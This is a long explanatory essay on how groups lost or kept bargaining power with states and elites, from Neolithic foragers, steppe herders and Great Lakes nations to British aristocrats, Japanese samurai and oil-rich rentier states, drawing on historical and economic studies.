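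Ancient DNA shows how much of the foragers' ancestry survived. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, which reports 317 genomes, finds a boundary from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, most ancestry changed from local forager to Anatolian farmer as farming arrived, while populations to the east changed little at that time. According to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, the resulting mixed population had about 80 percent farmer and 20 percent forager ancestry. The change was more complete in Denmark. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) finds that farmers there quickly replaced the foragers and mixed with them very little. About a thousand years later, migrants with steppe ancestry largely replaced those farmers.

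A population can have only 20 percent forager ancestry even if farmers did not kill or expel most foragers. Suppose 400 farmers move into a valley where 100 foragers live. If everyone survives and the two groups intermarry freely, their descendants will have 20 percent forager ancestry. If the number of farmers doubles before the groups mix, the share will be 11 percent. Violence and disease would also lower the share, and DNA alone rarely shows which of these happened.

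In many places, foragers and farmers probably lived near each other for generations. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared computer simulations with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people and concluded that mixing increased locally after the first farmers settled. Many foragers therefore seem to have joined farming communities, though their genes can't show whether they joined as equals.

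### Why steppe herders lost their military advantage

Herders on the Eurasian steppe, the grassland that runs from Hungary to Manchuria, were much harder to displace. For about two thousand years they threatened states with far larger populations. Boys grew up riding and shooting bows, so nearly every man could fight on horseback. Herders could raid a farming district and leave before an army arrived. They had few towns for an enemy to besiege, and they could move their families and animals out of an invader's way. Chinese dynasties often found it cheaper to buy peace with silk, grain and access to markets.

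An army that invaded the steppe also had to bring its own food. Feeding 50,000 soldiers a kilogram of grain a day for 90 days takes 4,500 tonnes. Carrying that much takes 30,000 camels at 150 kilograms each, not counting feed for the animals. Peter Perdue argues in *China Marches West* (2005) that supplies limited Chinese campaigns to about three months, after which the army had to turn back whether or not it had found the enemy.

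Guns and forts reduced the herders' military advantage. A farmer could learn to fire a musket in weeks, while skill with a bow on horseback took years. Russia built lines of forts across the western steppe, settled farmers behind them, then built new lines farther out.

The Zunghars, a western Mongol people, had the last great independent empire on the steppe, centered on what is now northern Xinjiang. Gunpowder alone does not explain their defeat by the Qing dynasty, which ruled China, because the Zunghars also had guns, and a captured Swedish officer helped them make cannon. Perdue gives more weight to supplies and diplomacy. By the 1750s the Qing dynasty could buy grain in its northwestern markets and store it in depots along its armies' route. Treaties with Russia in 1689 and 1727 had settled borders and trade, which gave Russia a reason not to help the Zunghars.

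A succession struggle then divided the Zunghars. One contender, Amursana, asked the Qing for help, and Qing armies occupied the country in 1755 with little fighting. When Amursana rebelled, the Qianlong emperor ordered his generals to kill those who resisted. Wei Yuan, a nineteenth-century Chinese historian, estimated that 40 percent of the Zunghars died of smallpox, 30 percent were killed by Qing troops and 20 percent fled. These figures are rough, but historians agree that the Zunghars almost disappeared as a people. The Qing then brought in soldiers and farmers from elsewhere.

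The Qing treated Mongols who had joined the dynasty very differently. These Mongols supplied cavalry, and their nobles kept titles and pastures under Qing supervision. The emperor attacked the Zunghars mainly to remove a rival, and settlement followed. The Zunghars' military strength had protected them for more than a century, but it also gave the Qing a reason to destroy them once the dynasty could.

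### How the Great Lakes peoples bargained with empires

Native peoples around the Great Lakes could offer Europeans furs and military help. The historian Richard White describes their relations with France and Britain in *The Middle Ground* (1991). He writes that from the mid-seventeenth century, Europeans "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

White thinks this kind of accommodation required an empire to meet people who lived outside any state and had roughly equal power. Each side also had to want something from the other, and neither could gather enough force to impose its will. The peoples of the region, whom White calls Algonquians after their main language group, regarded the French governor as a father, but expected a father to be generous and settle quarrels. France had the most influence when it gave goods freely and mediated between its allies, and lost influence when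 it used force.

Another historian, Gilles Havard, objects that France was in control and used mediation to manipulate its allies. White replies that the customs were mostly Native and that many French officials resented the time and expense they involved. His answer is persuasive, because officials would hardly have kept paying for a system they disliked if they had known a cheaper way to keep their allies. But White also accepts that such arrangements were rare, and James Merrell found nothing similar on the Pennsylvania frontier.

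After the French defeat in 1760, the Great Lakes peoples no longer had a French ally, but they could still make a war too expensive for Britain. The Government of Canada's *In Defence of their Homelands* explains that the British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, stopped giving the western nations gifts to save money and expected ammunition shortages to keep them quiet. In 1763 an alliance associated with the Ottawa chief Pontiac captured almost every British fort in the region, though not Detroit. Warriors also killed up to 2,000 settlers. Britain restored the gifts and drew a boundary that settlers could not legally cross.

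Native American nations that were useful to an empire still had no say in its peace treaties. When Britain recognized American independence in 1783, it gave up its Native allies' lands in a treaty that did not mention those allies. The United States treated the nations that had fought for Britain as conquered peoples. It also forced the Oneida and Tuscarora, who had fought on the American side, to give up land.

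Nations farther west formed a confederacy to defend the Ohio River as their boundary. In 1791 about 2,000 of their warriors won the greatest Native victory over American forces, killing 647 soldiers on the Wabash River. British officers advised the confederacy but refused to send troops. In 1794 a better-trained American army won the battle of Fallen Timbers, and the British would not help the retreating warriors. The confederacy then gave up most of what is now Ohio.

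### What changed after 1815

The Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a new confederacy and joined the British in the War of 1812, but he died in battle in 1813. According to the National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground*, the treaty that ended the war left the Great Lakes peoples no longer able to play one empire against another. British agents and traders kept some influence for almost another decade. But Kiel's *Re-drawing the Line* notes that Britain's economic interests were moving from furs to grain and raw materials, while the Americans saw little need for Native military allies.

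American officials paid much more attention to these nations after 1815. But their aim was to bring the nations under national control, as Warrick (2007) points out in *The American Indian Policy in the Upper Old Northwest*.

The end of imperial rivalry probably would have done less harm by itself. Britain had no European rival in the region in 1763 either, but the western nations still forced it to make concessions. By 1810, however, about 200,000 Americans lived in Ohio alone. The National Park Service's *Losing Ground* explains that the War of 1812 then killed important leaders and cost Native nations millions of acres, which made another large confederacy almost impossible. After 1815 the Great Lakes peoples no longer had an ally that needed them, and they had lost most of their power to fight without one.

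Treaties with the United States became harsher soon afterwards. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) summarizes his study of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. He used a computer to measure how similar their wording was. He then placed each one on a scale of harshness, based on what it required of the tribe, using some well-known treaties as reference points.

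Spirling found little evidence that terms for tribes changed after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with them and gave the House of Representatives more say. The important change had come in the 1820s, when tribes began to lose more under the treaties they signed. He concluded that institutional arrangements make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

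Spirling's dates fit the tribes' loss of bargaining power after 1815, but they can't separate the effect of Britain's departure from that of American population growth. The treaties' wording doesn't show whether the government kept its promises, and some early treaties with mild terms soon proved worthless. The law mattered more in the long run than his conclusion suggests, since Congress agreed to honor the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, and tribes later won important cases by relying on them.

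### Losing the bison

On the Great Plains, Native nations kept their independence longer, partly because the bison supplied food, clothing and shelter. In the late 1860s the United States still needed their agreement to build railways safely across the region. Several nations gave up large areas in return for annual payments and the exclusive right to hunt bison on the remaining land.

In 1871 tanners in England and Germany developed a commercial way to make leather from bison hides. Hunters rushed to the plains, and by one estimate traders shipped a million hides to England and France in 1875. The US government did not enforce the hunting rights in its treaties. Some generals encouraged soldiers to kill bison because they believed that Native people would not settle on reservations while the herds survived. By 1883 almost all the bison were gone.

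Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, compared bison-dependent nations in the area of the rapid slaughter with nations that had never depended on bison. The comparison excluded groups such as the Mandan, who lived among the herds but mostly farmed. For evidence from the time, they used the heights of nearly 9,000 Native Americans, measured between 1889 and 1903 by a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas. Children who don't get enough food usually grow less, so height is a rough measure of how well people ate.

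Before the slaughter, people from the bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than people from the comparison nations. This difference nearly disappeared among people born after the bison were gone. Heights in the two groups had followed similar trends among people born earlier, which makes the loss of the bison a plausible cause. But Boas did not measure a random sample, and the smallest or weakest children may have died before he could measure them.

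The 1900 census supports the evidence from heights. Among women born after the slaughter began, the share of children who had died was about 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations. Men from those nations were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation.

The economic damage lasted much longer than the slaughter. Between 1945 and 2019, income per person on the reservations of former bison nations was about 25 percent lower than on the comparison reservations. The gap was roughly $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars and did not shrink over time. Feir and colleagues found that differences in farmland, the Dust Bowl, the division of tribal land into private plots and the form of self-government could not explain it.

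They think a lack of credit helped keep these nations poor. The government pushed people into farming, while other businesses needed money that few nearby banks could lend. Nations with better access to banks in 1870 recovered more of their lost income. Most people also couldn't easily go elsewhere for work. They generally needed a government agent's permission to leave the reservation, and the law did not fully confirm their freedom of movement until 1940.

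These estimates measure how much worse the bison nations did than other Native nations. Because many of those other nations had also lost most of their land, the estimates leave out much of the harm that colonization did to both groups. The income data also cover only people on reservations, so they may miss some of those who did best by leaving.

### Colonies that wanted workers and colonies that wanted land

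The anthropologist and historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers who come to stay want land above all, so they try to remove or absorb the people already living on it. This can lead to genocide, forced removal, or schools that separate children from their culture. In colonies that depend on local labor, by contrast, the rulers have a reason to keep the population in place.

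Wolfe argued that American racial rules served white property owners by increasing the number of people enslaved and reducing the number counted as Native. The law made an enslaved woman's child a slave whoever the father was, which gave her owner another worker. Officials often stopped counting people as Native once they had enough white ancestors, which left fewer people with claims to land that settlers wanted.

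Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, argues that scholars have distinguished the two kinds of colony too sharply. Wolfe's approach works best for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where settlers became the majority. In places such as Algeria and Kenya, a minority of settlers took the best land and needed the people they had displaced to work it for them. Schayegh adds that colonial rulers used extreme violence against people whose labor they wanted as well as those whose land they wanted.

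Some African workers gained influence because colonies needed them, as Frederick Cooper describes in *Decolonization and African Society* (1996). Wage workers were a small minority of the population, but railway workers and dockers could stop a colony's exports. In October 1947, nearly 20,000 railway workers in French West Africa went on strike for equal treatment with French staff. They stayed out for more than five months on most lines, partly because relatives in the countryside sent food, and they won many of their demands.

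After the Second World War, France wanted to present its colonies as part of one French nation. African unions used this claim to ask for the same wages and benefits as workers in France. A labor law of 1952 gave wage workers a 40-hour week and paid holidays, and family allowances followed. Cooper argues that such demands made the empire more expensive and led French officials to doubt it was worth keeping. In 1956 France began transferring budgets to elected African governments, which would have to pay for further raises.

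Strikes were only one reason French rule ended, since the wars in Indochina and Algeria cost far more than family allowances for African workers. Workers also sometimes lost influence after independence. In Guinea, Sékou Touré rose to power as a union leader, then restricted strikes as president.

People can be needed for their labor and still have little protection, as in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. Tire makers wanted more rubber in the 1890s, and Congolese villagers had to collect it from wild vines. Company agents and soldiers took women hostage until the men met their quotas, and soldiers burned villages that resisted. Killings, hunger and disease caused an enormous number of deaths. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and estimates of the loss differ widely. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost*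 (1998), accepts an estimate that the population fell by about 10 million, but other researchers think the loss was much smaller.

Leopold's agents needed workers but gained little by keeping them alive. The agents' pay rose with the amount of rubber they delivered, and many expected to leave within a few years. Collectors often destroyed the vines, so the supply of rubber would not last. Villagers could not sell to a competing buyer because companies had exclusive rights to large territories. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts the most coercion when output is valuable and workers have poor outside options, which is close to the situation under Leopold.

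In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the need for workers did not protect the Herero. After they rebelled in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha set out to destroy them. Governor Theodor Leutwein objected partly because the colony needed them as laborers and cattle herders, but Trotha commanded the war. Tens of thousands of Herero died, many from thirst in the desert. Berlin later withdrew Trotha's order to shoot any Herero found in the colony, and the army put survivors in forced labor camps. By an official count, nearly half the prisoners died.

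Australia does not fit the contrast neatly either, because settlers wanted land but cattle stations in the north also relied on Aboriginal stockmen, who were paid much less than white workers. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen in the Northern Territory went on strike for equal pay and won it with help from trade unions. Many station owners responded to equal wages by dismissing Aboriginal workers and using helicopters and motorbikes to round up cattle.

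## What did aristocrats and warriors keep when their land or service lost its value?

Aristocrats and hereditary warriors often had estates or government offices to fall back on, unlike the Aboriginal stockmen who lost their jobs after winning equal pay. From the 1870s, cheap imported grain reduced the value of European estates, and Japan's government replaced its samurai with conscripts. These elites had much more to bargain with than weavers or farm laborers, but some did far better than others.

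### Cheap grain and British estates

In 1873, 363 people each owned at least 10,000 acres in England. David Cannadine notes in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) that half of them were peers, the hereditary nobles who sat in the House of Lords. According to *Aristocrats at Bay*, a First Things review of the book, he thinks landowners were still as powerful then as they had ever been.

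British aristocrats drew much of their income from farm rents. Parliament had voted in 1846 to end Britain's tariffs on grain, and railways and steamships later brought in cheap wheat from new farms on the American prairies. The price of a quarter of wheat (about 218 kilograms) fell from around 56 shillings in the early 1870s to less than 23 in 1894, and many tenant farmers could not pay their rent. On the Holkham estate in Norfolk, rents fell by 45 percent between 1873 and 1894, though landowners in livestock districts generally lost less.

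Historians disagree about how much landowners suffered when their land lost value. Lawrence Stone's review for the London Review of Books, *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, summarized Cannadine's view that many landed families suffered an unprecedented financial collapse between 1875 and 1925, which he blamed on cheap food imports and rising taxes.

Records of what 3,074 peers left when they died between 1858 and 2018 suggest that peers' personal wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression, but began to drop with those who inherited their titles in the early 1920s. Even then, the median peer left more than £1 million in 2018 prices.

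These records are weak evidence about land, however. They included no land before 1894, and the figures leave out "settled" land, which a family had legally tied up so that each heir could use the income but not freely sell the property. Most great estates were settled, so an estate could lose half its value without directly changing the figures, although lower rents would have left its owner with less to save.

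### Rents, votes and war

Falling rents alone did not end landowners' political power. In 1893, after almost twenty years of falling rents, the House of Lords could still reject Home Rule, a plan for a separate Irish parliament, by 419 votes to 41. Lord Salisbury, a great landowner, was prime minister for most of the years between 1885 and 1902.

The wider franchise was more dangerous to landowners. Reforms in 1884 and 1885 gave many rural workers the vote and redrew the constituencies, so they controlled fewer seats. But the new electorate gave the Conservatives large majorities in 1895 and 1900. In 1906 it elected a Liberal government, whose bills the Lords began to block.

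In 1909 David Lloyd George, the chancellor, needed money for old-age pensions and battleships. His budget raised income tax and death duties (taxes on the estates of the dead) and introduced a 20 percent tax on increases in the value of land. The House of Lords rejected it by 350 votes to 75, breaking a long custom of not blocking the government's finances. Lloyd George's Liberals lost their majority in the election that followed and then depended on Irish nationalists, who wanted to end the Lords' veto so that Home Rule could pass.

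After another election, King George V was ready to create hundreds of Liberal peers if the Lords kept resisting. They gave way by 131 votes to 114. The Parliament Act of 1911 allowed them to delay most bills for about two years and money bills for only a month. Landowners lost their veto because voters could now elect a government that did not need their support, and because the peers chose to fight over a budget that taxed the rich. The budget's land taxes raised little money, and Parliament repealed them in 1920.

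The First World War did more damage to landowners' wealth. The standard rate of income tax rose from about 6 percent before the war to 30 percent by its end, and the top rate of death duty then doubled to 40 percent. Peers who inherited their titles from 1920 onwards left estates worth an average of nearly £10 million less in 2018 prices.

Other rich people's share of Britain's wealth fell too. The richest 1 percent owned about 70 percent of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Peers seem to have become poorer mainly because governments taxed the rich, whether or not they owned land. But it is hard to separate the war's effect on taxes from the effect of wider voting rights, since a reform in 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men and many women.

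### Selling land and marrying money

The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 gave owners of settled estates more freedom to sell. The money from a sale still belonged to the family settlement, but the owner could invest it in shares or bonds instead of more land. In the 1920s land returned about 3 percent a year and other investments 7 or 8 percent, so an owner who sold land and reinvested the money could more than double the income from it.

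Many owners sold land, mostly to their own tenants. In 1921 the *Estates Gazette* announced that a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands*, a conference paper, converts this to about 6 to 8 million acres, but even 8 million would be closer to a fifth of the roughly 37 million acres in England and Wales. The historians John Beckett and Michael Turner think the importance of the sales has been exaggerated, according to *Reviews in History*.

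Rothery studied 250 members of the gentry, landowning families below the rank of peer, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*. They left an average of £78,000 each in personal wealth, and the total held up well through the depression. Rothery attributes this to their move out of land. But the families in his sample were richer than most gentry, and some of their personal wealth may have come from selling family land that they had freed from a settlement.

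Some peers married wealthy women. About 100 American heiresses married into the British aristocracy in the four decades before 1914. In 1895, Consuelo Vanderbilt brought the Duke of Marlborough a dowry of $2.5 million, which helped restore Blenheim Palace. *The Downton Abbey Effect* (Taylor, 2021) argues that these women replaced brides from English landed families, whose fathers could no longer afford large dowries because their rents had fallen. Taylor found a similar pattern over two centuries, but his data divide the marriages into only ten groups by date of birth, so other changes over time could explain the pattern.

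By 1896 about a quarter of peers were company directors. Others sought posts in the empire. *Babbled of green fields* (Bentley, 1990), another review of Cannadine's book, calls this a "lust for colonial postings". Hereditary peers also kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999, when Parliament removed all but 92 of them. But an owner who sold an estate gave up his authority over its tenants, and elected county councils had already taken over most of the local government that landowners used to run as magistrates.

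### How Irish landlords got a buyout

Irish tenants made it harder for landlords to profit from their land. From 1879 the Land League, a tenants' movement, organized tenants to withhold rent and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. In 1881 Parliament allowed courts to set fair rents, which were usually lower than what tenants had been paying. By 1902 many landlords were willing to sell, and representatives of landlords and tenants agreed on a plan that became the basis of the Irish Land Act of 1903.

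The government lent tenants the whole purchase price, which they repaid at 3.25 percent a year over 68½ years. It also gave landlords a bonus of 12 percent of the price. If a tenant who paid £20 a year in rent agreed to buy the farm for annual payments of £16, the price would be £16 divided by 0.0325, or about £492, and the landlord would receive about £551 with the bonus. Invested at 3.5 percent, that would bring in just over £19 a year, almost as much as the old rent, and the landlord would no longer have to collect it from tenants.

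Irish landlords did well from selling their land to tenants because they had powerful allies in the Conservative government and the House of Lords. The government hoped the sales would bring peace to the countryside. The sales did little to make farms more productive. By the early 1920s, tenants had bought more than half of Ireland's land.

The money did not preserve the landlords' influence. They had already lost control of county government to elected councils in 1898, and the Irish Free State, founded in 1922, owed them very little. During the fighting of 1919–23, republicans burned hundreds of country houses. Landlords who had sold early and invested elsewhere had less to lose.

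### Why Prussian landowners won tariffs

The Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, faced the same cheap grain as British landowners but persuaded their government to tax it. In 1879 they joined iron and steel manufacturers in supporting tariffs on grain and iron. The tariff on wheat began at 1 mark per 100 kilograms and reached 5 marks in 1887.

When Chancellor Leo von Caprivi cut Germany's grain tariff to 3.5 marks per 100 kilograms in trade treaties in the early 1890s, landowners founded the Agrarian League, which soon had about 200,000 members, and campaigned against him. He lost office in 1894. Even the lower tariff was valuable to growers. Wheat sold in England that year for the equivalent of about 10.7 marks per 100 kilograms, so the tariff would have added about a third to the price.

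The Junkers had more political protection than British landowners. The government never redrew the constituencies for the national parliament as cities grew, so rural votes counted for more. In Prussian state elections, the weight of a vote depended on how much tax the voter paid, and in 1908 the richest 4 percent of voters chose as many electors as the poorest 82 percent. The Junkers also held many of the highest posts in the army and civil service.

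German landowners also had more potential allies than British landowners did. In the early twentieth century, farming employed about a third of German workers but less than a tenth of British ones. Many German peasants supported grain tariffs, while British voters cared more about cheap bread. When British Conservatives campaigned for tariffs in 1906, they lost badly.

The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argues in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) that old elites accept democracy more easily when they have a party that can win elections. British Conservatives had an effective local organization, supported by the Primrose League, a social and political club with about a million members by 1891. They could lose the Lords' veto and still expect to return to power.

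German Conservatives had a weak party and depended on the Agrarian League and on officials who pressured rural voters. After the revolution of 1918 ended Prussia's unequal franchise, many Conservatives turned against the new republic. Alfred Hugenberg, who became leader of the main conservative party in 1928, helped Hitler into power in 1933.

Ziblatt's explanation fits both countries, but Britain also won the First World War, and its landowners had already moved much of their money out of farming. These landowners may have built a stronger party because democracy threatened them less. The Junkers held on to their land longer than many British families did, then lost all of it after 1945, when the Soviet occupation authorities seized the large estates in their zone without compensation.

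### The samurai's stipends

Japan's samurai, a hereditary warrior class, ruled the country until 1868. With their families, they made up about 5 or 6 percent of the population. Most samurai households owned no farmland and instead received a yearly rice stipend from their lord, which a son inherited along with the duty to serve. Because Japan had been largely at peace since the early seventeenth century, many samurai worked as officials.

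Most of the men who overthrew Japan's old government in 1868 were samurai. In 1871 they abolished the lords' domains and took over paying the samurai stipends, which soon consumed roughly a third of government revenue. The lords kept large personal incomes, which gave them less reason to lead a revolt.

In 1873 the government began conscripting 20-year-old men from every class for three years of service. Peasants rioted against conscription, and samurai lost their special place in the army. The government also began taxing samurai stipends and offered cash and bonds to samurai who gave up their stipends. About a third of those eligible accepted.

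In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory for everyone else. Samurai received bonds worth a certain number of years' stipend, and the bonds paid a fixed rate of interest. The terms were more generous for people with smaller stipends:

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of bonds | Interest rate | Yearly interest (yen) | Share of old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 years' stipend | 5% | 25,000 | 25% |
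| 950 | 7.75 years' stipend | 6% | 442 | 46.5% |
| 20 | 14 years' stipend | 7% | 19.60 | 98% |

A former lord with a stipend of 100,000 yen therefore lost three-quarters of his yearly income, while a poor samurai lost almost nothing at first. But the lord could still live very well. The average samurai in the 7 percent group received bonds worth about 415 yen, which paid around 8 sen (0.08 yen) a day, when a day laborer in Tokyo earned about 24 sen.

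Inflation then hurt the poorer samurai badly. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the fixed interest on their bonds bought only about half as much rice. Many sold their bonds to pay for food or start a business, and many of the businesses failed.

### Rebellion and bank shares

The largest revolt began in January 1877 in Satsuma, a former domain in southern Japan. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped found the new government but left it in 1873. His followers besieged Kumamoto Castle for about seven weeks but could not take it from a garrison made up largely of conscripts. The government sent around 60,000 men, including former samurai it had recruited as police, and defeated the rebels in September.

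Many samurai in Satsuma received special bonds that paid 10 percent a year on ten years' stipend, which fully replaced their old income, so losing money does not explain why Satsuma rebelled. But they had lost the right to carry swords in public, their domain and their place as the country's soldiers.

The government also let samurai exchange their bonds for shares in new national banks. By 1880, 153 of these banks had opened. Former lords and court nobles owned about 44 percent of the shares and other samurai about 32 percent, but many samurai supplied capital and did not run the banks. Yamamura (1967) questioned the common view that samurai led the growth of modern banking. Basco and Tang (2017), in *Japanese Credit Supply and Growth*, summarize his conclusion as a "minor impact on banking".

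Even passive shareholders might have become less willing to fight the government. The economists Saumitra Jha, Kris Mitchener and Masanori Takashima have studied whether bank shares won support for reform this way. In *Swords into Bank Shares*, Jha presents Japan as one of three countries where new financial assets helped build coalitions for reform, but says the Japanese research is still in progress.

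The timing only weakly supports this idea. Most of the banks opened after the Satsuma Rebellion started, so they could not have prevented it. No revolt on that scale followed, but the army's victory could explain that just as well. Many former samurai kept opposing the government peacefully and joined the movement for an elected parliament. Others became officers, policemen and teachers, and men from Satsuma and its ally Chōshū led most Japanese governments for decades.

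### When states needed mass armies

Conscripts replaced samurai while many governments were building much larger armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies became much larger after 1859, both in total and as a share of the population, and smaller after 1970. The French Revolution of 1789 brought no clear increase across these countries.

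Onorato and colleagues chose 1859 because France made the first major military use of railways that year, in a war in Italy. Before then, armies had to live off the land or carry their food by wagon, much as Qing armies had on the steppe, so an army of a million men would soon have starved. Railways could supply armies of 10 percent or more of a country's population. By the 1970s, missiles could hit distant targets accurately, so governments had less use for such large armies.

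Countries with more railway track mobilized more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer. The effect of railways might be overstated if governments that wanted big armies also built more track, but earlier research found that governments expecting a war usually took control of existing railways and seldom built new ones. Onorato and colleagues had no similar check for missiles. The war in Ukraine is another reason for caution about the missile finding, since Russia and Ukraine have each used hundreds of thousands of soldiers as well as precise missiles.

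Rulers had to persuade ordinary people to fight. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites began to provide public services and take less for themselves in the late eighteenth century so that ordinary people would accept military service. Armies did not grow dramatically until several decades later, but governments that had already begun to conscript their citizens may have needed their cooperation.

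Military service did not always bring the vote quickly. Japan introduced conscription in 1873, but only about 1 percent of its people could vote in the first national election in 1890, and most men did not gain the vote until 1925. In the United States, by contrast, the Vietnam War helped persuade lawmakers to lower the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

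Heavy taxes on the rich, which Scheve and Stasavage have linked to mass warfare in other work, did not last as long. Britain's top rate of inheritance tax reached 80 percent after the Second World War and fell to 40 percent by 1988. The end of mass armies may have weakened the case for high rates, but voters had also elected a Conservative government that wanted lower taxes.

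## Do states that live on oil ignore their citizens?

Governments that raised mass armies needed their people to fight and to pay for the war. A government with enough oil can hire soldiers and build hospitals without taxing anyone. According to rentier state theory, such a government has less reason to bargain with its people. Tilly expected something similar of states that drew their revenue from exports.

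The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". A rent is income above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60.

Hazem Beblawi, who edited *The Rentier State* (1987) with Giacomo Luciani, added the conditions that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help to produce it. A country that exports copper can meet this definition, but one that exports coffee usually can't, because coffee takes many workers and most of the money goes to private growers and traders.

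### Low taxes, generous spending and strong police

Low taxes may keep people quiet because those who pay nothing have less reason to ask where the money goes. If so, a government that starts taxing should face more demands for a say, even if it spends no more than before. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted this, arguing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but never pressure for democracy.

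Oil can also pay for public jobs, subsidies and contracts that buy loyalty. In that case, support for the ruler should depend on how much the government hands out and should weaken when the oil price falls, whatever the tax rate. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs.

If rulers spend oil money on soldiers and police, people in oil states may want democracy as much as people elsewhere but face more force when they demand it. Oil states should then have unusually large security budgets. In March 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to Bahrain to support its government while it crushed mass protests. A rich ruler can combine force with other methods of keeping power, so it is hard to measure how much each one matters.

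### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted how democratic a country was five years later. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, the country's earlier score and whether it was a rich industrial country.

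Countries with more oil had lower democracy scores. Where fuel exports made up about 45 percent of the economy, as in Nigeria or Kuwait, oil lowered the predicted score by about 1.5 points. But oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the net effect of a discovery is smaller. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93, compared with only 0.16 if the average income were $8,000. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score, which fits Beblawi's definition.

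Ross also tested whether low taxes, government spending and military spending help explain oil's effect on democracy. If one of them does, the effect should shrink when the calculation includes it. The effect shrank by 17 percent with taxes, 7 percent with government spending and 6 percent with military spending. Each explanation therefore has some support but accounts for only a small part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared after two or three years.

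The main weakness of such comparisons is that Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a clear effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

### Comparing countries with their own past

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that kind of comparison central to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using records that went back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy declined as resource income grew in eight, increased in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

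Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that Haber and Menaldo had failed to make a necessary comparison between changes in oil states and changes in other states. Suppose oil states rise from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale of democracy while other states rise from 35 to 65. The oil states have gained 10 points, but that is 20 fewer than the other states gained. Andersen and Ross found that both groups became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the oil states changed much less.

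They also pointed out that oil mattered little to most governments before then. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006. A few foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. The theory predicts an effect only once the government receives the money.

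From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. They did so five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted as oil producers only countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person.

The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimated that a $2,618 rise in annual oil income per person lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if oil's influence changed in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. They admitted they could not prove nationalization was the cause. In one of their comparisons, six of the eleven long-standing producers were on the Persian Gulf, so something else about that region might explain part of the gap.

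Oil may also have helped determine which Gulf states exist. Without it, Britain might have had less reason to protect small sheikhdoms such as Qatar, and larger neighbors might have absorbed them. Modern data include the small oil monarchies that survived but leave out similar places that lost their independence.

### Rulers who gained and rulers who didn't

A government can decide to look for oil but can't choose when it makes a giant discovery, so Brausmann and Grieg (2023) used the timing of such discoveries to study how oil affects a dictator's hold on power. They found that a large discovery reduced a dictator's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 percent, which they explain with a model in which the ruler and the opposition both buy weapons. The result fits the idea that oil pays for repression, although a dictator could also survive longer by spending the money on public jobs.

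Oil seems to do less to keep elected leaders in power. Andersen and Aslaksen (2013), in *Oil and Political Survival*, studied more than 600 periods of leadership in up to 152 countries. Resource wealth affected how long leaders lasted in autocracies and partly democratic states, but not in full democracies.

Kurtz reports in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that oil is associated with less democracy only where it is cheap to extract and very profitable. This makes sense if the link depends on rents, since a $70 barrel that costs $60 to pump leaves the government little to spend.

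*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) avoids many of the problems with comparing countries by following 939 Brazilian towns through four elections from 2000 to 2012. Brazil gives coastal towns a share of the royalties from offshore oil under a formula based on geography, population and the world oil price. Mayors can't influence the formula, and the wells are usually too far away to affect local business.

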